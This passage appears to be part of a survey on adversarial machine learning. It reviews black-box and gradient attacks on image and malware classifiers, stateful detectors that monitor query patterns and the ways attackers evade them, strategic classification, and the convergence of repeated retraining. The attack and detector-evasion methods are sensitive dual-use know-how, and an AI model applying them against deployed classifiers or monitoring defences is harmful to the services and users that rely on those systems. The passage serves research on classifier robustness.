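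Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial models run by Clarifai, one that recognized brands and one that recognized celebrities. Both models were harder to fool than the research networks, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from the steps it discards except how long the next ones should be. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a way to use the failures too. Their attack repeats three steps:

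1. A binary search between the current misclassified image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary, much as in the 2005 method.
2. The attacker sends many copies of that point, each with a little random noise *u* added, and averages the noise. Noise that produced a wrong label counts as +*u*, and noise that produced the right label counts as −*u*. The average points approximately along the gradient, straight across the boundary.
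3. The attacker moves in that direction, away from the boundary, and halves the move until the network gives the wrong label.

The second step works only near the boundary, because anywhere else nearly all the copies would get the same label and the average would give little information about direction. The attack starts with 100 noisy copies and uses more as it closes in.

The table gives the median straight-line distance from the original after a fixed number of queries, for 100 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

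| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any error | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Any error | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Boundary Attack | One chosen error | 87.5 | 82.9 | 40.9 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | One chosen error | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

HopSkipJumpAttack found adversarial examples closer to the original images in 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did in 20,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it brought roughly 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 per pixel of the originals in 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack took 20,000 to do as well. Making the classifier give a particular wrong label still took many more queries, especially with 1,000 classes.

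Later attacks dropped the binary search. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by trying both at the same distance. If only one of them fools the network, that direction is better, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the boundary lies.

### Watching for clusters of similar queries

All these attacks send the classifier many nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that the defender keep a record of each account's queries and look for clusters. Their detector compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If the average distance is too small, the defender cancels the account. The detector measures distance with a separate network trained to treat a picture as similar to a rotated or brightened copy of itself.

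The Boundary Attack still succeeded every time in tests, but it set off the detector 288 times per adversarial example, so an attacker would need about that many accounts. That is one alarm per 51 queries, about the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images before it can respond.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner then attacked their own defence. They altered each query before sending it, so that the queries looked less alike but the classifier would probably still give the same answer. The most effective version, which used a network trained to make such alterations, succeeded 76% of the time and reduced the number of alarms to 97. An attacker could also avoid alarms by sending enough unrelated images to push the attack queries out of the record. They estimated that, with a record of 10,000 queries, this would raise the price of one adversarial image from about $20 to about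 $1,500.

The detector misses attackers who prepare their images on a copy of the classifier and send only the finished result. Nor does it stop someone who will accept any misclassified picture, since the classifier in the experiment was 92% accurate and so got about one ordinary image in 13 wrong. It can also flag honest users. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set it to flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. At that 0.1% rate, a customer who submits thousands of pictures could easily lose an account.

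The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on how many queries the attack takes, and that number of queries kept falling. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used newer attacks to get past the same detector with as few as two or three accounts. They needed fewer accounts partly because any error counted as success, instead of only a chosen one.

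*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name, designed for attackers who can open as many accounts as they like. It compares queries across all accounts and refuses to answer suspicious ones. To compare them quickly, it reduces each image to a small set of hashes, short codes that are computed from pieces of the image but don't reveal those pieces. Nearly identical images share most of their hashes. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. No attack succeeded when the attacker kept sending queries after being detected.

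### What a refusal gives away

Li and colleagues had tried several countermeasures against Blacklight, but Feng and colleagues found one that worked. A refusal means that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so an attacker can use refusals to learn how different the queries have to be and adjust the search. Feng and colleagues added this method to six existing attacks and tested them against Blacklight and three other detectors. Success rates against the best of these defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100%. At commercial prices, the extra queries usually cost less than a dollar per image, and about $18 in the most expensive case.

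The obvious fixes didn't help much. A stricter similarity threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate on ordinary images from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with a second detector also failed. The defender could hide refusals by returning random labels, but then an attacker might get a wrong answer just by submitting the same unaltered picture twice.

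Some of this difficulty is inherent in the approach. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a detector of this kind can catch at a given rate of false positives. A defender can tune the threshold to catch more attack queries, but only by accepting more false positives.

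Detectors have continued to improve. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes one that the attack of Feng and colleagues can beat only by adding a substantial amount of noise to the image. The paper argues that any other attack would need just as much noise to evade the detector. This is a prediction about attacks nobody has designed yet, but the evidence for it comes mainly from an attack three years older than the detector, and Blacklight had also held up against the attacks known at the time.

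### Both sides adapting during an attack

In these experiments, only the attacker adapts. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses* that this puts the defender at a disadvantage, because an attacker who can keep experimenting will eventually learn how a fixed defence responds. Companies usually freeze a classifier once they have tested it, since retraining might introduce new faults. The boundary then doesn't move during an attack, but the defender can still change how the system answers. It might refuse a query, or give a misleading label only when the query appears to be part of an attack.

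Tsingenopoulos and colleagues treat the contest as a game in which both sides learn by trial and error. The attacker adjusts the size of its steps and how it disguises each query, and the defender adjusts when to refuse or mislead. Each side can find its best response if the other doesn't change, but once both adapt, what worked earlier in the attack may stop working. They expect a renewed arms race. Their argument shows why a fixed detector is a poor choice, but it doesn't establish that an adaptive one would win.

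A defender could also retrain the classifier on the attacker's queries, which would move the boundary. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues ask whether such a classifier would settle on the right boundary, or whether an attacker could mislead it and evade it at the same time. Much depends on how the defender labels the queries. Labelling them all as malicious might prevent evasion. But a search for the boundary crosses it repeatedly, so many of the queries will resemble legitimate inputs, and the retrained classifier would begin to reject real legitimate inputs. An attacker who only wanted to make the classifier useless could send such queries to cause these errors.

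## 2009 to 2020: who moves first, and when repeated retraining settles

If attackers and defenders keep responding to each other, they may reach a point where neither has a reason to change. Game theory has two standard descriptions of such a point. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing alone, suits a contest in which both sides choose without seeing the other's move. In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, solution, the follower sees the leader's choice before replying, so the leader commits to the choice that works out best for it after that reply.

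A defender who publishes a classifier moves first, as the leader, because the attacker can study it before choosing an input. The defender behind the naive spam filter of 2004 did badly as leader because they did not anticipate any reply. Setting aside cases where the attacker has several equally good replies, a defender who anticipates the reply can do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, because they can always commit to the equilibrium classifier.

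### When both sides move at once

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, studied a contest in which the two sides move simultaneously and their interests conflict but are not exact opposites. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, consider it too pessimistic to assume, as many earlier models had, that the attacker wants to do the defender as much harm as possible. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to catch spam with almost no false positives.

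In their game, the defender chooses the weights of a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter the messages. The defender's cost is the loss on the altered messages plus a penalty that usually grows with the weights. The attacker's cost is a separate loss on the same messages plus a penalty for altering them. To predict what the two sides will do, Brückner and colleagues make four assumptions:

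1. Both sides move at the same time.
2. Each knows both cost functions and every available move.
3. Each tries to make its own cost as low as possible.
4. There is exactly one equilibrium.

Without the fourth assumption, the defender might prepare for one equilibrium while the attacker plays another, and the result could be arbitrarily bad for either side.

At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), the penalties curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, and each side chooses from a bounded, convex set. Proving that there is only one is harder. Brückner and Scheffer published conditions for this in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The proof relied on the sum of two matrices having a certain stability property whenever both matrices have it, which is not generally true. The 2012 paper gives corrected conditions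 on the losses, the penalties and the importance each side attaches to each message.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy in practice, so Naveiro and colleagues replace it with a forecast. The defender draws many possible versions of the attacker's costs and beliefs, works out the best attack for each, and estimates the probability of each attack as the share of draws in which it is the best one. The defender still has to list the possible attacks in advance, so the forecast can't anticipate a new kind of attack.

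### Raising the threshold in advance

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) studied a defender who publishes the classifier and expects people to respond. In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy books that nobody reads. Keeping the rule secret is unreliable, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from past decisions.

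Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose honest score is at least 60. Anyone can raise their score by up to one point, for instance by opening another account, without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender sets the threshold at 60, people with honest scores of 59 or more get in. A lender who anticipates this sets the threshold at 61. People between 60 and 61 then raise their scores and get in, while those below 60 can't reach the threshold, so the lender makes no errors.

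Retraining alone may not get the lender to 61. At a threshold of 60.5, everyone with an honest score between 59.5 and 60.5 ends up at 60.5. If honest scores are evenly distributed, half of these people deserve acceptance. A lender who looks only at this data and minds both kinds of error equally gains nothing by rejecting the whole group. The threshold can therefore stay at 60.5, which is a Nash equilibrium even though the lender still accepts people with honest scores as low as 59.5. In this example, every threshold from 60.5 to 61 is an equilibrium. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that the equilibrium thresholds form an interval and that the leader's solution is the strictest of them.

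Hardt and colleagues get a similarly simple answer for many features if every input has a difficulty score and moving to a higher-scoring input takes effort equal to the difference in scores. Moving to an input with an equal or lower score takes no effort, so the defender gains nothing by treating inputs with the same score differently. The best classifier is then a threshold on the difficulty score. The defender can find it by testing candidate thresholds on labelled examples, allowing for how far people will move.

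This is a strong assumption about costs. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that it requires changing one input into another to be free in at least one direction for every pair of inputs, which seems unrealistic. But Hardt and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. This holds even if the defender knows the correct label for every possible input.

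Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how much of a burden it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. They rated removing a web address as a heavy burden, because the spam might need it, and changing the number of words as a light one. Their classifier beat a standard linear one even when they gave it the wrong estimates and allowed only a little gaming. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) used the same setting with a different formula for the burden of changing features. A classifier that ignored gaming was 81% accurate when nobody altered their posts and about 54% accurate when they did, barely better than guessing. In both experiments the researchers calculated the spammers' responses from assumed burdens, so the results show how damaging gaming could be but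 don't measure how much gaming real spammers would do.

### Honest people pay for the higher threshold

In the earlier example, a person with an honest score of 60.3 deserves the loan but now has to gain 0.7 points to get it. The lender wrongly rejects as a bad borrower anyone in this position who can't raise their score, or won't because it feels dishonest.

Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a classifier as the average cost that deserving people would have to incur to be accepted. They prove that, under broad assumptions about costs, any classifier that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden. The lender can therefore choose a compromise between 60 and 61, but cannot gain accuracy without raising the burden.

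The burden can also fall more heavily on some groups. If gaining each point is twice as hard for one group, its members may be able to gain only half a point, and those with honest scores between 60 and 60.5 will lose loans they deserve. Even when gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, a group can be worse off if its deserving members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 US credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. The score difference comes from real data, but the study assumes how hard it is to gain a point, so its estimate of the effect's direction is more reliable than its estimate of the size.

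### When to choose a classifier at random

A defender can also train several classifiers and pick one at random for each input, so that the attacker doesn't know which one will be used. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first show that hiding a single classifier gives little protection. If the defender can efficiently learn a classifier of some type from labelled examples, an attacker who sees enough of its outputs can efficiently learn to copy it.

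They then consider a defender with two classifiers that disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs. The defender uses the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise. An attacker who prepares an input to fool the first always succeeds when the defender uses it, and succeeds with probability 1 − Δ when the defender uses the second. The overall chances of success are:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)Δ for an attack on the first classifier
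- 1 − *p*Δ for an attack on the second

The attacker targets whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender does best by using each half the time (*p* = 1/2), even if one is much more accurate. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, where Δ is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree. If they disagree on 20% of inputs, randomizing reduces the attacker's success rate from 100% to 90%.

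That gain is modest and shrinks as the classifiers become more accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack still works at least 95% of the time. Taken literally, the model implies that the best choice is two classifiers that are as different as possible, however inaccurate. Vorobeychik and Li call that strategy clearly unreasonable and attribute it to the narrow focus on targeted attacks.

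Their answer changes when the attacker tampers with inputs indiscriminately. In their simplest version, a fixed share of the tampering succeeds whichever classifier the defender uses. The defender's choice matters only for the remaining inputs, where the more accurate classifier does better, so the defender should usually use it every time. An exception is when the more accurate classifier is much easier to attack, because randomizing between the two can then draw the attacker towards the less accurate one.

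These results also assume that the attacker targets one classifier at a time. An attacker who can find an input that fools both classifiers succeeds every time, whatever the value of *p*.

### A condition for retraining to converge

These models describe where a contest might settle, but a defender who keeps retraining may never get there. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) found conditions under which repeated retraining does settle. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A spam filter's predictions are also performative, because spammers change their messages in response.

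In their model, θ stands for the parameters of the defender's model, and D(θ) for the data that result from using it. In each round, the defender finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous parameters produced. A model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same parameters again. The convergence condition uses three constants:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two sets of parameters are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most ε*d* apart. The distance between two sets of data is the average distance that examples have to move to turn one set into the other, using the shortest arrangement.
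- **Smoothness, β.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in an example or in the parameters.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards in every direction at least as sharply as (γ/2) times the square of the distance.

If two models' parameters differ by *d*, their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the gradients the defender uses in retraining differ by at most βε*d*. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this difference can move its lowest point by at most βε*d*/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to the same stable point from any start. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to that point by a factor of about 1,000.

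In an invented example adapted from one of their proofs, the defender estimates a single number, the average value of some feature of the attacks, starting with an estimate of 0. Attackers respond to each estimate by moving the true average to 1 + *s* times that estimate, and retraining then sets the next estimate to the new average.

| *s* | Successive estimates | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Approaches 2 |
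| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1.5 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | Grows without limit |

With squared-error loss, β equals γ, so the ratio is the size of *s*. When *s* is −1, a stable estimate exists at 0.5, but a defender who starts at 0 never reaches it. The spam filter that alternated in the 2004 simulation also learned only from the latest round. If this defender trained on the two latest rounds, the estimates would be 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and so on, approaching 0.5.

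The defender can also make retraining settle by adding a penalty for large parameters, but this may reduce accuracy. When *s* is 1.5, adding the square of the estimate to the loss halves each new estimate, and the estimates approach 2. But an estimate of 2 moves the true average to 4, so retraining settles on an estimate that is half the true average.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender, using records of 18,357 people who could manipulate three of the ten features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly, and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A method that took one small step per round instead of retraining fully also settled when responses were weak. None of the tested settings met the theorem's condition for that method, so the condition isn't necessary for it to settle.

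A general guarantee still needs all three assumptions. For each one, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case that violates only that assumption and in which retraining never settles. In one case, the loss is linear, so its minimum is always at one end of the allowed range. Even a tiny shift in the data in response to the model can move the minimum to the other end, and the parameters alternate between 1 and −1.

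### A stable model can be a bad one

In the invented case with *s* = 0.5, the stable estimate of 2 is exactly right, so the defender can't do better. But stability only means that no other model does better on the data that results from deploying this one. A different model might lead to different data and do much better on it.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible model. In a version with specific numbers, the loss is θ²/2 − θ*z*, where θ is between −1 and 1 and the data respond with *z* = 0.75θ. For any fixed *z* in that range, the loss is lowest at θ = *z*, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A defender who starts at 0.8 moves to 0.6, then 0.45, and approaches 0, the worst model.

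After the data respond, the defender's loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ². It rises from −0.16 to −0.09 to −0.05 and approaches 0, the worst possible value. The lowest loss, −0.25, is at θ = 1 or −1. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the previous round's data but raises it once the data respond.

The lender who stopped at 60.5 and the one who chose 61 differed in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification, the leader's solution is the model with the lowest loss on the data that result from its own use. They also prove a limit on how far any stable model can be from the best one, and this limit is small when the data change little in response to the model. Miller and colleagues give an example in which the limit is too large to be informative.

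Miller and colleagues suggest finding the best model by first estimating how the data change in response to different models, then choosing a model that accounts for those changes. This can work well when the changes follow a simple pattern, but a defender has to learn that pattern from attackers, who may have reasons to hide it.

### Neural networks and inventive attackers

Neural networks violate the assumption of strong convexity. If two units in the same layer swap places, along with their connections, the network computes the same function with different parameters. The loss therefore has several equally low points, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one. Retraining could move from one to another even if the data barely changed. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring changes in the model's predictions rather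 than in its parameters. Its guarantee still requires the data to respond weakly enough to the model.

Attackers can also respond too abruptly for the theorem to apply. A slight change in a spam filter's weights may make a different word the easiest disguise, and every spammer might then switch to it. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example where the outcome is 1 whenever the defender's estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the estimate alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable estimate exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when decisions depend on whether a prediction passes a threshold, as when a filter blocks or delivers a message.

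The basic theorem assumes that the defender sees all the data a model produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the defender sees only a sample, retraining still gets close to the stable point if the ratio is below one half. But the number of examples their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is of little use for images, which have many features.

The theorem also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. Attackers who learn or invent new methods break this assumption. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendation algorithm. Their responses would have changed as they learned, even if Amazon had not changed the algorithm. When spammers began to put text inside pictures, an old filter received messages unlike any its defender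 had seen while using it.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) allows some of the change in the data to come from causes other than the model. Retraining can then settle under a weaker condition, because less of the data responds to the model, but the stable point can move between rounds. If attackers invent new methods quickly enough, the defender may keep moving towards the latest stable point and never reach it. The theory can't predict how quickly people will invent such methods, so finding out whether the defender catches up requires experiments with many rounds.

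## 2013 to 2017: small changes that fool neural networks

Theorems about neural networks are hard to prove, but the networks turned out to be easy to attack. The attacks of 2004 and 2005 worked on filters that add up word weights. Biggio and Roli recall that by the early 2010s, more people were coming to think that a classifier with a curved boundary might be harder to evade. In 2013, two groups published evidence against this idea, one using malware and the other photographs.

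### Following the gradient past a malware detector

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues start from a malicious input *x*⁰ and solve

minimise *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*⁰) ≤ *d*_max

where *g* is the classifier's score, high for malicious inputs, *d* is a distance and *d*_max is the perturbation budget. The attacker computes the gradient of the score, takes a small step in the direction that lowers it, moves back inside the budget if the step has left it, and repeats until the score stops falling. This works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, whatever the shape of its boundary. The attacker doesn't stop on reaching the boundary, because a defender could catch an input that has barely crossed by adjusting the threshold slightly.

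The main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing content from a PDF can break it, but adding content is easy, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. With the false positive rate fixed at 0.5%, a linear detector missed nearly every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding the same keyword, usually "/Linearized".

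Detectors with curved boundaries were harder to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so the attacker couldn't use the gradient to choose a direction. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the objective that pulls the input towards known harmless files, and the attack on the networks became much more successful. Some later defences also looked strong because their gradients were of little use to attackers. An attacker who didn't know the detector did almost as well by training a copy on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

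They also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear model classified it as a 7. With the extra term, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network *f* give an image *x* a chosen label *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂, subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel between 0 and 1

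Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the straight-line length of the change. The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they replaced it with a loss that is small when the network confidently answers *l*:

minimise *c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

The constant *c* sets how much the size of the change counts. They solved this problem for a series of values of *c*, looking for the smallest change that gave the chosen label.

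"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports that a barely visible change could make a network misclassify an image, for every image and network tested. In the paper's best-known pictures, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labels altered images of quite different objects "ostrich". The average change over 64 images was 0.0065 of the brightness range, less than 2 of the 255 levels in an ordinary digital image.

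It was more surprising that small changes could fool neural networks than that spammers could get past filters by rewriting messages. The networks did very well on photographs they had never seen, so researchers had assumed they would treat two indistinguishable pictures alike. Tests with random noise had not revealed the weakness. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, accuracy was still 51%, but calculated changes about one sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, although researchers had expected each change to exploit a quirk of one particular network.

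### One step of size ε

The 2013 search was slow, taking more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network in a later comparison. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

*J* is the training loss, θ the network's parameters and *y* the correct label. The attacker computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, then raises the pixel by ε if the derivative is positive and lowers it by ε if it is negative. Every pixel changes by the full amount the L-infinity limit allows. The spammer who lowered both features by the same amount in the earlier two-feature example was making this move. It is the best move when the score is linear, but on a neural network it relies on the gradient staying roughly the same over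 the whole step.

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet network of the time, labelled the photograph a gibbon after a change too small to see. The change used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record.

They measured their error rates on smaller images, with larger changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, ε = 0.25 made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That change is a quarter of the brightness range and easy to see, but the digits are still readable because they are almost purely black and white. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%.

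In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the fast method on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The smallest changes they tried, 2 levels out of 255, halved a network's accuracy, and larger changes up to 32 levels did little more damage. Accuracy fell almost to zero at 128 levels, when people couldn't recognize the pictures either. Their more effective attack took many steps of one level each, recalculating the gradient every time and keeping each pixel within ε of its original value. Defenders later used attacks of this kind in training.

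### Stepping to a flat boundary, again and again

The fast method takes ε as given. DeepFool instead estimates how far away the boundary is. At each point *x*ᵢ it treats the score *f* as linear and takes the shortest step to where that linear score would be zero:

*r*ᵢ = −*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) / ‖∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)‖²

Suppose a detector accepts everything inside a circle of radius 5, using the score *a*² + *b*² − 25, and the attacker starts at (6, 8), which is 10 units from the centre. The score there is 75 and the gradient (12, 16) has length 20, so the first step is 75/20 = 3.75 units towards the centre. The score is then about 14.1 and the gradient has length 12.5, which gives a second step of 1.125 units. A third step of about 0.12 brings the total change to 4.998 units, while the boundary is 5 units from the starting point. Because these steps approach the boundary without crossing it, Moosavi-Dezfooli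 and colleagues lengthen the total change by 2%.

When a classifier has many classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary of each rival class and steps towards the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three steps. They reported the length of the change as a fraction of the length of the image, treating both as vectors of pixel values.

| Network (2015 results) | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign |
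|---|---|---|
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

The fast gradient sign method used the smallest per-pixel change, ε, that fooled the network on 90% of images. Measuring changes by straight-line (L2) length puts that method at a disadvantage, since it changes every pixel by the same amount. But DeepFool's changes were also smaller on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when measured by the largest change to any pixel.

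Measuring robustness with an inaccurate attack can mislead a defender about whether a defense is working. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on examples from the fast method, then measured its robustness with both the fast method and DeepFool. The fast method overestimated the effect of the retraining and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Trading the size of the change against success

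DeepFool accepts any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the 2013 approach, in which the attacker picks a target label *t*, and improved nearly every part of it. They designed their attack to test a defence that had stopped the earlier ones. In its straight-line version, it looks for the change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ)

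*f*(*x*′) = max(max{*Z*(*x*′)ᵢ : *i* ≠ *t*} − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ, −κ)

*Z* is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, so *f* measures how far the target class's score is below the highest other score. If the target is ostrich and the scores are 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 2 for ostrich, *f* is 9 − 2 = 7. With κ = 0, *f* reaches zero when ostrich's score equals the highest other score, and after that the search can improve its result only by making the change smaller. With a larger κ, the search continues until ostrich's score is higher than every other score by at least κ.

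The constant *c* now multiplies the second term, so it sets the weight on reaching the target label. If *c* is too small, the image barely changes and the attack fails. If *c* is too large, the search reaches the target label quickly but with an unnecessarily large change. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with *c* below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but less efficiently. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried 20 values of *c* for each image, halving the range each time, and ran up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

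Using scores instead of the usual training loss made a large difference, because the training loss was about half a million times steeper at the nearest adversarial example than at the original image. A value of *c* large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. The search also varied *w* instead of the pixels themselves, with each pixel equal to (tanh(*w*) + 1)/2. This value is always between 0 and 1, so the result was a valid image.

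They compared attacks on Inception v3, another ImageNet network. The table gives the average size of the successful changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Where the table gives no success rate, the attack succeeded every time.

| Attack (2016 results) | Distance | Any wrong label | Average target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
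| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.064 (2% succeeded) | none succeeded |
| Many small sign steps | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.01 (99% succeeded) | 0.03 (98% succeeded) |

These images contain 268,203 numbers, and an L2 distance of 0.32 is equivalent to changing only one of them by about a third of its range. On CIFAR-10, the new attack's average L2 distance to the easiest wrong label was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. The new attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones but took no more than a few minutes per image.

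The fast method produced the chosen label only 2% of the time, even though such examples existed for every image at about a tenth of the distance. A defender who tested the network only with that method would have concluded that it resisted nearly all targeted attacks. A successful attack with a fixed ε proves that a change within that limit can fool the classifier, but a failed one may only mean that the attack changed the image in the wrong direction. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack instead give an upper limit on each image's distance to the boundary.

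### Fooling a network the attacker has never seen

All these methods need the network's gradient, but keeping the network secret doesn't reliably prevent attacks, because an input made to fool one model often fools another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. When they enlarged the changes designed for one network to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the other misclassified 43% of the altered digits, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size.

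Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack a commercial service. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, which trained a network on them by a method it didn't reveal. The network was 94.97% accurate. From then on, they used only the labels it returned:

1. They took 150 new digits and asked MetaMind to label them.
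2. They trained a network of their own, the substitute, on those labels.
3. They moved each image a small step in a direction to which the substitute's answer was sensitive, and asked MetaMind to label the results. This doubled the collection.
4. They retrained the substitute on the larger collection and repeated the process, for six rounds of doubling in all.
5. They applied the fast gradient sign method to the substitute and sent MetaMind the altered digits.

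With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits. Papernot and colleagues then trained a new substitute, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This substitute was only 67% accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the digits they altered with it. A substitute can be a poor classifier and still be useful, as long as its decision boundary is close to the target's. The second attack needed about 6,400 labels, after which the attacker could alter any number of digits without further queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that attacks using 800 queries had success rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

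Digits favour the attacker because they remain readable after large changes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested transfer among five ImageNet networks. Changes made to fool one network, typically about 23 levels out of 255, left the others only 5% to 39% accurate. Changes of less than 2 levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly.

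When Liu and colleagues altered an image so that one network would give it a chosen wrong label, another network gave that label at most 4% of the time. When they calculated each change against four networks at once, a fifth network gave the intended label for 11% to 46% of images. They sent the images made using one such group of four to Clarifai, whose training data and model they didn't know. They judged that 76% of the images received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the intended one.

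Keeping a model secret therefore does little to stop an attacker who will accept any wrong label and a visible change to the input, but the attack is harder if the change must be invisible or produce a particular label.

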